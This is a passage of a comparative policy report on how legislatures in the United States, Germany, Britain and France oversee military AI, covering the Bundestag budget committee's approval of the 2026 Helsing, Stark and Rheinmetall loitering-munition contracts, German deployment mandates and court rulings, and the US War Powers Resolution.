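# How parliaments oversee military AI: the United States, Germany, Britain and France compared

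## What a parliament can control when armed forces adopt AI

Military AI is software that learns from data or reasons over it, and that armed forces use for anything from logistics to choosing targets. In a democracy the government commands those forces and decides most of what they buy, while the legislature approves the money, makes the law and can ask for explanations. Parliamentary oversight of military AI covers what elected members can stop, what the government has to tell them, and when. Countries differ widely on all three, and most legislatures outside the United States and Germany have only weak control over their armed forces, with or without AI.

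### Software that advises and weapons that choose

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to approve. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and planning platform, which came out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. By March 2026 every US combatant command used the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Palantir says, in a news report carried by LexisNexis, that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets.

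An autonomous weapon system needs no such approval. Once a person has activated it, it can select and engage targets without further human action. An example is a loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that searches an area before striking) that dives on any radar it detects. Some loitering munitions don't qualify because they wait for an operator to confirm the target. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe Ukrainian drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own, because Russian jamming disrupts the radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system if the operator has already chosen the target, but a software update that let it choose targets itself would make it one.

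Discussion of military AI often centres on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", although the technology's uses are much broader, according to *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI says in its 2026 yearbook that policymakers have paid growing attention to the wider subject only since 2023.

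Decision-support systems also escape parliamentary oversight because of how armed forces buy them. A new fighter aircraft passes through formal stages over many years, and Goussac and Boulanin point out that these stages provide oversight as well as administration. AI usually arrives instead as part of a new platform, an upgrade to an old one, or software that serves several at once. Representatives of Palantir and the arms company Anduril told British MPs that product timelines in their sector run to weeks or months. Some suppliers sell AI as a service with continuous updates, so within months troops may be using a different version from the one a committee heard about.

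Maven had no line of its own in the defence budget, where a legislator would most naturally look for it. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) lists its funding as a five-year Army contract worth $480 million in 2024, a follow-on of roughly $100 million later that year, and a modification worth up to $795 million in 2025. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April 2026 that the platform would get its own budget line only on becoming a "program of record", a status the Pentagon planned to give it by the end of September, some nine years after Project Maven began. Congress did know about the platform, since Palantir's chief technology officer told the House Armed Services Committee in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users and asked for more funding.

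### Where a legislature can act

A legislature can exert control at four points: money and contracts, the decision to use force, the rules for using a system, and investigation afterwards.

Funding is the earliest point at which a parliament can control military AI. Members can refuse money, cut it or attach conditions to it. In Germany, the Bundestag's budget committee sees every defence contract worth over 25 million euros before the ministry signs. The US Congress uses two kinds of law, written by different committees. An authorising law, such as the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), sets up programmes and lays down policy for them, and an appropriations law then provides the money.

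Dividing oversight between authorising committees and appropriators can weaken both. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) found that the authorising committees overseeing US intelligence agencies held the classified knowledge while the appropriators controlled the money, and that agency officials much preferred dealing with the appropriators. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* reports that a Senate plan to combine the two powers "quickly and quietly died". Both works concern intelligence rather than weapons, but a classified AI programme could easily raise the same difficulty.

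The decision to use force is the most dramatic point of control, and it is most often associated with Germany. *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* (Wagner, 2017) also lists Austria, Denmark, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey among the countries whose parliaments can veto a deployment. These votes usually concern the mission, its size and its purpose, so a member who supports the mission may also be accepting a targeting system that nobody has mentioned.

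Rules for use set out who approves a target, what tests a system must pass and how much a person must check. Legislatures could write such rules into law, but the executive writes most of them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress. In the EU, civilian AI law does not set these rules either, because the AI Act excludes military use.

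Last, parliaments can investigate through hearings, demands for documents and special committees. Nearly all parliaments have these long-established tools, but having them is little evidence of effective oversight. *Parliamentary Oversight of National Defence Industry*, by Jasutis, Fuior and Tagarev, draws on a 2021 survey of NATO countries' parliamentary delegations and describes oversight of arms companies as underdeveloped in many cases.

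At any of these points, the legislature's power may take one of four forms. Suppose a ministry wants to buy software that ranks targets. If the rule is prior consent, the ministry cannot sign the contract until the legislature or one of its committees agrees. If the rule is only notification, the ministry must tell the legislature that it is about to sign or has just signed, but the contract stands even if members object. A reporting requirement is a legal duty to give the legislature information by a set date or after an event, also without needing its agreement. For this software, that could be a yearly account of how many targets it proposed and how many of those officers rejected. In an inquiry, members take the initiative, choosing the question and calling for papers and witnesses.

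A parliament has a veto only where its consent is required. Notice, reports and inquiries work indirectly, through embarrassment, the next budget or a change in the law. But members give consent once, based on what they know at the time, and this weakness matters a good deal with software because the product will change.

No legislature can apply any of the four to a single strike as it happens. One reason is secrecy, since a public debate about a target would warn the target. The other is speed. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists "decision compression" among the effects of armed forces adopting AI faster than anyone governs it. The term means shortening the time between finding a target, approving it and striking it. In the 2026 war on Iran, US forces reached a pace of 1,000 targets in a day, an average of one every 86 seconds. A single vote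 in the House of Commons takes about a quarter of an hour, enough time for about ten strikes at that pace. Parliaments therefore have to vote earlier, on the purchase, the war or the rules, or investigate afterwards. In between, the only check on a given strike is the officer who approves it, and a rule could set in advance how much time that officer has.

### Fifteen legislatures compared

Parliaments do not always use the powers they have. *Overseen or overlooked?* (Auerswald, Lagassé and Saideman, 2025) is the fullest comparison of how legislatures watch their armed forces. It covers fifteen democracies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Brazil, Chile, South Korea, France and the United States. A shorter article, *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald, 2023), sets out the method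 and main results. The three political scientists used interviews in each country to judge whether legislators have access to information, are willing to do the work of oversight, and can use what they learn in ways that get the attention of officers and ministers.

Only the Bundestag matched the US Congress in overseeing the armed forces. Elsewhere, many defence committee members have no access to classified material, and most committees have very small staffs. Members of the Chilean Congress were still trying to find out how much the armed forces spent. When asked whether they thought about the legislature when making decisions, most officers said no, or not much.

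The three researchers found wide variation within British-style parliaments, continental parliaments and presidential systems, although they had expected the type of constitution to explain the differences. Two other factors explained them better. The first is the number and focus of the committees that deal with defence, since a committee that also handles foreign affairs often treats defence as the lesser subject. The second is how far the executive controls those committees, which depends largely on party politics. Canada and Britain have much the same system, but Canadian parties keep their members in line while British backbenchers are freer to dissent. In Belgium, Finland and Norway, parties in a coalition want some scrutiny of a defence minister from another party, but not so much that a scandal damages them all.

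A November 2025 Canadian Press story, carried by the radio station CJME, gives an example of executive control. In 2021, a Canadian parliamentary committee was studying sexual misconduct among senior officers. The governing party had no majority in Parliament but held the committee's chair, and Saideman says the chair prevented a report that would have criticised the defence minister.

Militarism led both Germany and Japan to catastrophe in the Second World War, but their parliaments now differ sharply in their power over the armed forces, which makes these results hard to explain by history alone. Wagner traces the Bundestag's unusual powers to Germany's militarist past, while Japan competes with Canada, Chile and Brazil for last place. In an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Saideman describes a Japanese parliament whose members lack security clearances and argue almost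 entirely about whether the constitution permits armed forces at all. A defence minister was once asked to name the ships based in Djibouti. The memory of disaster led Japanese politicians to argue over whether the forces should exist, which crowded out interest in what they were doing. Something similar has happened with military AI, where the argument over banning autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from decision support.

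Germany also fits the party-politics explanation poorly, because coalition governments elsewhere in Europe tend to produce middling oversight. Its institutions probably explain why its oversight is stronger. The defence committee can see classified material and launch inquiries with special investigative powers. A parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces assists the committee and reports to it directly.

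The study is a limited guide to AI because it rates the oversight of armed forces in general. Its ratings are based on interviews and the researchers' own coding. A high rating shows that officers take the legislature seriously, but it does not show that the forces behave better as a result. Saideman wrote that the benefit of a more engaged parliament in Japan was unclear. The rankings could also change, and the 2023 article warned that polarisation might weaken even Congress.

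### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators with oversight powers still have to decide how to spend their time. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two approaches, and political scientists still use their terms. In "police patrol" oversight, members routinely examine an agency's work to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens, interest groups and the press complain, and act when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz thought fire alarms the more efficient of the two, so a Congress that seemed idle might be relying on others to report problems. Fire alarms can also deter violations if officials believe that someone may complain.

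Fire-alarm oversight depends on who can raise the alarm. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews later work on biased complainants, in which an agency's client protests when it refuses a benefit but keeps quiet when it grants one in error. Secrecy is a worse problem. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon that "intelligence is a black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government.

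A few groups can alert parliaments to problems with military AI, but their incentives to do so are uneven. Google employees protested loudly against their company's military AI work in 2018. Suppliers have strong reason to complain that purchasing is slow, but much less reason to complain that it is careless. The people under the strikes have the strongest grievance, but they usually live abroad, have no vote in the country that struck them and may never learn that software proposed the target. This strengthens the case for parliaments to carry out routine checks of their own rather than wait for complaints.

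Legislators also have the least reason to carry out patrols. Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House Intelligence Committee in 2005, compared with 104 by the committee on foreign affairs, and attributed the gap to how few votes secret work wins. Lagassé and Saideman found the same incentive in Canada, where opposition parties would rather criticise the government in public than monitor the forces in confidence. One Canadian MP opposed getting a security clearance because it would have stopped him from talking about what he learned.

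### Four views of control

Democracies have responded to these difficulties in different ways, and most combine several approaches. One is prior consent, which requires the executive to get the legislature's agreement before it signs a large contract or sends troops. Germany practises this most fully. Supporters argue that a veto is the only power that takes effect in time.

The US Congress relies on rules and reporting requirements set in law. The government may act without a new vote, but it must follow those rules and account for its actions.

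Committees in Britain and France can rarely stop a purchase, so the case for parliamentary control there rests mainly on inquiry. Defenders of these committees argue that ministers and officers take more care when they expect to explain themselves in public.

Others would leave control to the executive, which has its own directives, lawyers and commanders. They argue that legislators lack the expertise, secrecy and speed that modern war requires.

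## The case for consent before purchase: the Bundestag's budget committee

Parliament can most easily refuse a weapon before the state has bought it, when no unit has trained with it and no factory has hired people to build it. The minister and the company both want a signature, so members of parliament can get information and concessions from them that would be hard to get a year later. Once a contract exists, a parliament that changes its mind has to pay to get out of it and explain to soldiers why their equipment is going back. Supporters of prior consent therefore want legislatures to settle their doubts about military AI at the point of purchase. The best-known example of prior consent is the Bundestag's budget committee, which can veto large defence contracts.

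### How a 25-million submission works

The German government submits a paper, known as a 25-million submission, to the committee for any defence contract over 25 million euros. The rule comes from a resolution of the committee, usually dated to 1981, when the threshold was 50 million Deutschmarks. No statute seems to require these submissions for contracts paid from the ordinary defence budget. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026), the published agenda for the committee's meeting on 25 February, cites the relevant law beside several other requests for consent, including one for 579.5 million euros of extra spending on telecommunications and satellites, but cites none beside the defence contracts.

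German lawyers generally treat such resolutions as politically but not legally binding. The distinction matters little in practice, because a minister who ignored the committee would have to ask the same members for money the following year. In a press release on an earlier round of purchases, *Haushaltsausschuss genehmigt Beschaffungs- und Entwicklungsprojekte in Höhe von über 4,4 Milliarden Euro*, the defence ministry (BMVg) described the committee's decisions as the basis on which it draws its funds.

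A submission starts with the procurement office in Koblenz, which negotiates the contract with the supplier. The defence ministry prepares the case for the contract, and the finance ministry sends the submission to parliament under its own name. The defence committee then considers it, but only advises. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026) for that committee's meeting on 8 July, for example, includes a submission on the 14th amendment to a contract under HERKULES, the armed forces' large IT programme. The budget committee makes the decision, without a vote of the full Bundestag.

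Five members of the budget committee, one from each party group, do most of the reading. The February agenda names the same five for every defence item that day, with a Christian Democrat as rapporteur and the others as co-rapporteurs. It went out six days before the meeting, as did the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2025) for the session of 17 December. The papers probably circulate earlier, at least sometimes, since Reuters reported the value of the February drone contracts two weeks before the vote, in a story Arab News published as *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026).

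Committee members see more than the public does. Some submissions carry the lowest German secrecy grade, "for official use only", which lets members read them but not discuss them openly. Only one of the two drone submissions in February had this marking, but the public agenda listed no suppliers or sums for either.

If members want changes, they can attach a *Maßgabebeschluss* to the committee's approval, a resolution setting out what the ministry must do in return. The committee might cap the spending or ask for regular reports. In June 2026 it insisted on a competitive tender for fuel containers, according to *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Four Bundeswehr Procurements, Including F123 Anti-Submarine Systems* (2026), from the defence newsletter Großwald. The governing parties hold a majority on the committee, so any condition needs support from at least some of the minister's own allies.

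Five people have to review a large number of contracts. The ministry counted 103 submissions in 2025, up from 97 the year before, according to Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement*. The 2025 submissions were worth more than 83.5 billion euros, an average of about 810 million each. Defence Industry Europe's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* describes a single round that included 21 billion euros for soldiers' personal equipment. Nobody can examine thirty contracts closely in the time available, and reviewers must divide their attention between the drones in such a package and items such as frigates and boots.

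### Ten years of argument over the Heron TP

The committee's power has delayed at least one weapon for years. The defence ministry began pressing for armed drones in the early 2010s and later chose the Heron TP, an Israeli surveillance drone that can carry missiles. In June 2017, shortly before an election, the Social Democrats (SPD) refused to approve leasing it, although they were governing with the Christian Democrats. The two parties formed another coalition in 2018. The budget committee then agreed to lease the drones for nearly a billion euros, but without weapons, because the coalition had promised a full legal and ethical debate before arming them.

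The ministry held public discussions in 2020, and the defence committee heard experts that October. In December the SPD's leaders said the debate had not gone far enough and withheld their agreement. The party's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, had supported arming the drones and gave up the post in protest. After the SPD won the 2021 election, its coalition agreement with the Greens and the Free Democrats allowed armed drones under binding and transparent conditions and rejected extrajudicial killing. The defence and budget committees approved the missiles in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

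This is probably the best evidence for prior consent, since without the veto the ministry could have bought the missiles years earlier and published its rules for using them later, or not at all. It is weaker evidence for parliamentary control than it first appears, because the SPD could say no when the Christian Democrats needed its votes, but an opposition party with the same doubts would have lost. The long debate did not clearly change anyone's mind, and the war in Ukraine did more to settle the question. Critics could fairly say that German soldiers abroad had gone without armed cover during the delay.

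### The drone contracts of February 2026

Four years later the committee decided on a larger purchase within a few weeks. On 25 February 2026 it approved the first attack drones for the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, from two young companies, Helsing in Munich and Stark Defence in Berlin. Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus are loitering munitions whose on-board sensors and AI propose targets to an operator, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant, Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026). They attack only after the operator gives approval, so as the ministry described them, they are not autonomous weapon systems.

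Press reports give different figures for the deal, mostly because of rounding, and the Bundestag's public agenda gives none. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) puts the first orders at 536 million euros in total, which matches the 268 million each in Defense News. The German agency dpa rounded the total to 540 million in *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026). osna.fm's *German Bundestag Approves €150 Million to Procure Loitering “Kamikaze” Drones* gives a much lower figure because it mistakenly values each of that day's six defence contracts at 25 million euros, which is the approval threshold, not the price.

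The first orders were a small part of what the ministry wanted. It had negotiated framework contracts, which fix terms for later orders without obliging the state to place them. Helsing's could have grown to 1.46 billion euros and Stark's to 2.86 billion, but the committee cut each to 1 billion. In a proposal obtained by Reuters and quoted by the trade site DroneXL (2026), its members argued that without parliamentary control there was a risk of "billions in de facto budget commitments over a long period".

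The ministry needs the committee's renewed approval for any orders beyond 1 billion euros for either company, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Defense News wrote that options could add a billion to each first order, which would make the ceiling nearly 1.3 billion, but the lower figure fits the combined limit of 2 billion that Reuters reported. A newsletter, Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*, says the committee must approve every order. That may turn out to be true in practice, whatever the resolution requires. The committee's agenda that February also included, as a separate submission, the first order under an existing framework for thermal-imaging devices.

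The members had good reason to hold some money back. In German trials in October 2025 all 17 HX-2 test flights succeeded, according to DroneXL, but a briefing from Kyiv put the drone's hit rate in Ukraine as low as 36 per cent under Russian jamming, a figure Helsing disputes. The Virtus missed its target in all four attempts in trials with British and German forces. Both companies still got first orders of the same size. The contracts let the government withdraw if a drone fails its qualification tests. The committee added reporting duties so that it could follow progress, because the ministry planned to let soldiers train on the drones during testing, which saves time but raises the risk.

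Members argued most in public about Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who co-founded Palantir and holds a stake in Stark. The Greens wanted to know how much influence the stake gave him. The ministry sent members a confidential report describing the stake as passive. Stark said it was below 10 per cent and gave a written commitment that Thiel had no access to its business. Defence minister Boris Pistorius and Andreas Schwarz, the SPD's lead member on the defence budget, said they were satisfied. The Greens were not, but they did not block the deal. This was a success for prior consent, since a supplier seems unlikely to give such a commitment to a committee that could only hold a hearing.

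### Rheinmetall's contract, and what members knew

A third contract followed in April, for Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, which had missed the first round because it had no working demonstrator to test. Schwarz had already told Defense News that Rheinmetall's offer would get the same spending plan as the other two, saying, "We want to treat everybody equally".

*Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* (Tassev, 2026), an article in the left-wing daily *junge Welt*, cites a report in *Der Spiegel* that the ministry had asked the committee to approve the deal but had not yet told members the prices or quantities. It also quotes Reuters, which had seen the finance ministry's submission and reported a first order of about 300 million euros within a framework of about 2.4 billion. The two reports came out on the same day, so *Der Spiegel* may have described the situation just before the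 committee received the submission, or members may have known the totals but not the price of each drone. Neither report shows that members still lacked the figures when they voted two weeks later.

The committee approved the framework on 15 April, according to *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract* (2026), from the trade site Defensemirror, which puts the first order at around 2,500 drones. A week later, Rheinmetall (2026) announced signing a contract "worth billions". Tassev expected the 1-billion cap to apply here too, but neither Defensemirror nor Rheinmetall mentions one.

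| Supplier and drone | First order | Ceiling the ministry sought | Ceiling after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing, HX-2 | about €268m | €1.46bn | €1bn |
| Stark Defence, Virtus | about €268m | €2.86bn | €1bn |
| Rheinmetall, FV-014 | about €300m | about €2.4bn | unclear |

### Conditions on money but not on autonomy

None of the reported conditions covers what the drones' software may do. The committee limited the spending and asked for reports, and the contracts require proof that the weapons work. Just before the February vote, IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist research group, complained that the ministry was buying the drones without the ethical criteria for their use that were central to the Heron TP debate. IMI opposes the whole purchase and thinks those criteria served mainly to make armed drones respectable, but it is right that the criteria had dropped out of the discussion.

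The ministry had told members that the operator keeps control of the whole engagement, so they could argue that they had no need to regulate autonomy. The ministry's assurance is a fair description of the drones on offer, but it is also a statement of policy, and the committee did not make it a condition. The drones will keep changing after the vote, because the contracts contain an innovation clause meant to keep the technology up to date for years, as Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026) reports.

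Some of the AI may not have been in place when members voted. IMI quotes a Bloomberg report, based partly on an internal Bundeswehr presentation, that the HX-2 drones tested by a Ukrainian regiment lacked the AI components that were supposed to let them fly without a pilot. Rheinmetall says that the operator of its FV-014 stays involved in decisions at all times. But it also advertises that one person can control several drones at once, with automated routines for finding and ranking targets, and its announcement describes them as "autonomous recce and strike drones". An operator controlling six drones has less time to judge each target than an operator controlling one, and a ministry could move from one drone per operator to six without buying anything.

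The committee does see some software changes. On 25 February it also had to approve an amendment covering a new software release for the NH90 military helicopter, because the amendment cost more than 25 million euros. Whether a change comes back to the committee therefore depends on its price. An update that let a drone attack without an operator's approval could cost very little, or the framework contract might already cover it, and the ministry would then not need to ask the committee.

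### The threshold and the law to speed up procurement

Some officials think the committee already reviews too many contracts. *25 million euro threshold* (Table.Media, 2025) reports that Annette Lehnigk-Emden, head of the Koblenz procurement office, reopened a long-running dispute over the threshold in August 2025, and describes members as debating how much say to give up. One argument for raising the threshold is that prices have more than doubled since 1981, so the rule now covers contracts that the people who set it would have thought too small to review. Another is that a committee with fewer papers might read the important ones more carefully.

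The argument against raising the threshold concerns which contracts the committee would no longer see. In the round of purchases that the ministry's press release describes, a threshold of 100 million euros, for example, would have left the Arrow air defence system, at about 4 billion, with the committee, but not underwater reconnaissance drones for 52 million or anti-tank mines for 67 million. The committee would lose control over little of the spending, but software and small drones cost less than ships and missiles, so a higher threshold would remove them first. For military AI, adding a second test based on what a system does would be more useful than any change to the threshold, because it could bring a small targeting contract to the committee and let a large order for trucks go through without it.

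The Bundestag has instead sped up other parts of the procurement process. A new procurement law took effect on 14 February 2026, eleven days before the drone vote, and runs until the end of 2035, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Investing in the German defence sector*. According to the lead committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026), the ministry can more easily avoid open tenders on grounds of national security, can pay suppliers in advance, and no longer has to split contracts into lots for smaller firms. If a losing bidder's challenge fails at the first stage, an appeal no longer holds up the contract.

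Submissions over 25 million euros have continued under the law, but two provisions may weaken them. First, the ministry may now start an award procedure before it has secured the money, as long as it tells the bidders. The committee can still refuse, but it may be refusing a supplier that has already won a competition, which is harder. Second, contracts that include IT should provide for updates and upgrades, which, according to the report, should go ahead without new award procedures or individual checks. The report defines an upgrade as more than a minor change in what the software does. The governing parties also want the EU to make it easier to license companies to deliver automated updates that add new functions. A paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Innovationsfreundliche Beschaffung und “aktive” Lagerhaltung von Loitering Munition für die Bundeswehr*, had proposed buying loitering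 munitions on much the same basis.

The Christian Democrats argued that the Bundeswehr would get modern equipment sooner and update it more often, and the government insisted that it would still award contracts properly. The argument for faster updates has force, because a drone that cannot adapt to new jamming is soon useless, and sending every patch back to a committee would do real harm in a war. The Left Party called the law a huge gift to the arms industry. It recalled that ministries had bought masks directly during the pandemic and paid far too much, and it cited federal auditors' criticism of weak safeguards against corruption in the procurement office. The Greens objected that they had received the amendments only a day before the committee met. Both parties voted against the bill. The far-right AfD voted for it, although it complained that speed would not fix bad planning.

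Hardly any of this argument was about how new software might change a weapon. The experts at the public hearing in November 2025 included the head of Stark Defence, a state secretary from the defence ministry, an employers' representative, a trade unionist and a critic from IMI.

### The European Defence Fund's condition

The European Union funds joint defence research and development by companies from several member states through the European Defence Fund, which has about 8 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. The European Parliament and the member states' governments set the fund's terms together in Regulation 2021/697. Regardless of a project's price, Article 10 bars the fund from supporting the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and engaging targets in strikes against humans.

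The ban has one stated exception, for early warning systems and countermeasures with a defensive purpose, but its wording leaves other gaps. It covers only strikes against humans, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to a drone built to destroy radars or empty vehicles. The text does not settle the harder case of a tank with a crew inside. A weapon also stays eligible if human control is possible, even if its users might later choose to operate it without that control. The ban applies only to the fund's own money, so a member state can still pay for the same weapon from its national budget. Germany's national budget funds the HX-2 and Virtus contracts.

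Even so, the Bundestag's budget committee could borrow the idea. The next time the ministry asks to go beyond 1 billion euros, the committee could require it to return before installing any update that lets the drones attack without an operator's approval. Ordinary updates against jamming would go ahead as before. To enforce the condition, members would have to know which updates make that change. The governing parties have asked for a yearly report on faster procurement, starting at the end of 2027, with figures on how far the ministry carries out regular software updates. The report will go to the defence and economic committees, and its figures will not show whether any update removed the need for an operator's approval.

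## The case for consent before force is used: Germany's parliamentary army and three weaker rules

Many supporters of prior consent think the decision to fight matters more than the decision to buy a weapon, which doesn't settle where or against whom the armed forces will use it. Fighting puts soldiers and foreign civilians at risk, and a small operation can grow into a war that nobody planned. These supporters argue that elected legislators should make the decision to fight themselves and answer to voters for it.

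A mandate, the text that members approve, sets out the task, the area and the number of troops, and it can leave out weapons that members do not want used. In December 2015 the Bundestag sent reconnaissance aircraft, a tanker plane and a frigate to join the campaign against Islamic State, but no aircraft to drop bombs. Mandates usually last a year at most, so the government has to come back and describe the operation again, which suits software better than the budget committee's single approval.

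### How Germany got a parliamentary army

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not explicitly require the Bundestag to approve missions abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court derived the rule in 1994, after the government had approved deployments in Bosnia and Somalia on its own. The opposition SPD and the Free Democrats (FDP), who were then in government, both took the matter to court. The court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) rejected the complaints and allowed missions outside NATO territory. But it criticised the government for acting alone and required the Bundestag's approval for any deployment of armed forces, normally in advance.

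The judges relied on the constitution's provisions about the armed forces and on German constitutional tradition since 1918. They called the Bundeswehr a "parliamentary army", meaning that the executive does not control it alone. The Bundestag can refuse a mission but cannot order one, and the government commands and runs each operation. The Kunduz air strike of 2009, which a Bundestag inquiry later examined, took place under a mandate that members had approved.

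### What the 2005 Act requires

The judges left the details to the legislature, which took eleven years to settle them. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), the official text of the Parliamentary Participation Act, defines a deployment as any case in which members of the Bundeswehr take part in armed operations abroad, or in which the government has to expect that they will. Planning and preparation do not count, and neither does humanitarian aid if the troops carry weapons only for self-defence and nobody expects them to be drawn into fighting.

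The government must send its request in good time before the mission starts. The request must state the task, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, so a party that wants changes has to get them before the cabinet adopts the text.

AI would fit most naturally under capabilities. The Act does not require the government to say whether troops will use software that recommends targets, or how long an officer must spend checking each recommendation. But the list of contents begins with "in particular", so the government could add these details, and a governing party could make its votes depend on their inclusion.

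A simplified procedure covers missions of low intensity and importance, such as a scouting party armed only for self-defence, or individual soldiers serving in a NATO operation. The request goes to all members, and the Bundestag counts as having consented unless a parliamentary group or 5 per cent of members asks for a debate within seven days. The government can use the same procedure to extend a mandate whose content has not changed, even if the troops' software has changed.

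The Act lets the government send soldiers before the Bundestag consents if danger is imminent or if a public debate would endanger people whom the soldiers are about to rescue. The government must still inform the Bundestag before and during the mission, ask for consent without delay, and end the mission if members refuse. The Bundestag consented to the Kabul evacuation in this way on 25 August 2021, nine days after the first German aircraft had landed and a day before the airlift ended. Members can also revoke their consent to any mission later.

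### The AWACS and Libya judgments

The AWACS case is the most useful precedent for AI because the soldiers involved had no weapons to fire. Shortly before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Turkey feared an Iraqi attack, and NATO sent AWACS radar aircraft to watch Turkish airspace. Germans made up about a third of the crews. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and refused to ask for a mandate, and the Bundestag voted 303 to 274 against an FDP motion demanding one. The FDP then went to court.

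In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. It ruled that consent is necessary when the circumstances give concrete grounds, and not just a theoretical possibility, to expect that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. The radar crews met the test because they could pass data to missile batteries and direct fighter aircraft. Even unarmed people take part in an armed operation if they supply information that matters for the use of weapons or if their reconnaissance directly guides that use. The court refused to assess each part of a joint military system separately, and said that doubtful cases should be decided in parliament's favour.

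They also settled when the Bundestag must vote. NATO had authorised its forces in advance to attack aircraft that entered Turkish airspace with clearly hostile intent, so whether Germans would take part in combat depended only on whether Iraq attacked. A vote after the shooting started would have come too late, so the Bundestag must decide before anyone starts a process that is practically impossible to reverse. This reasoning could apply almost unchanged to a weapon that responds by itself.

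In March 2003 the court declined to order an interim halt to the flights, and its ruling came five years after them. A German general told the judges that Germany could not in practice withdraw its soldiers without putting the whole AWACS operation in doubt. The right to revoke consent is probably weaker in shared systems than it appears in the Act.

The other case began on 26 February 2011, when two German transport aircraft carrying armed soldiers flew 132 people, 22 of them German, out of the Libyan desert town of Nafurah. The foreign minister had telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the evening before, but the government never asked the Bundestag for a vote. The Greens lost their complaint in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015), though most of the reasoning strengthened the Bundestag's position. The court held that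 a mission needs no particular military importance to require consent, that a humanitarian purpose does not exempt it, and that the court can fully review whether danger was imminent.

The Greens lost because the evacuation was over before the Bundestag could have voted, so members had nothing left to decide. In such cases the government only has to inform them, but it must promptly tell the whole Bundestag, normally in writing, why it acted, how the mission went and what the outcome was.

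This exception could matter a good deal for AI, because an operation planned with the help of software might be over within an hour. If it began as a real emergency, members would get a report but no vote. A strike that ministers had prepared for days would not qualify for the exception. In the AWACS case, the judges rejected a claim of imminent danger because the evidence of a coming conflict had built up over weeks.

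### Weaker rules in the United States, France and Britain

The American War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, lets the president act first. The president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The forces must stop within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorises the action or extends the deadline. They can have up to 30 more days if they need them to withdraw safely. On paper this is strict, since an operation has to end if Congress does nothing.

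Presidents have avoided the deadline by disputing the meaning of "hostilities". In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past the sixtieth day. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operations were not hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk and were not in sustained exchanges of fire. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs, noting that drones carried out most of the strikes and that the crews could not hit back. Under this interpretation, the law applies less as a war relies more on remote and autonomous weapons.

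Congress has no easy way to respond. The resolution allowed the two houses to order a withdrawal by a vote the president could not veto, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on another law almost certainly made that provision unenforceable. Members now have to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. They tried again during the war on Iran in 2026. American courts have mostly declined to rule on such disputes, whereas the German court sees deciding them as part of its role.

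Article 35 of the French constitution, revised in 2008, requires the government to inform Parliament of an intervention abroad within three days of its start and to state its aims. Parliament may debate the information but may not vote at this stage. If the intervention lasts more than four months, the government needs Parliament's authorisation to continue.

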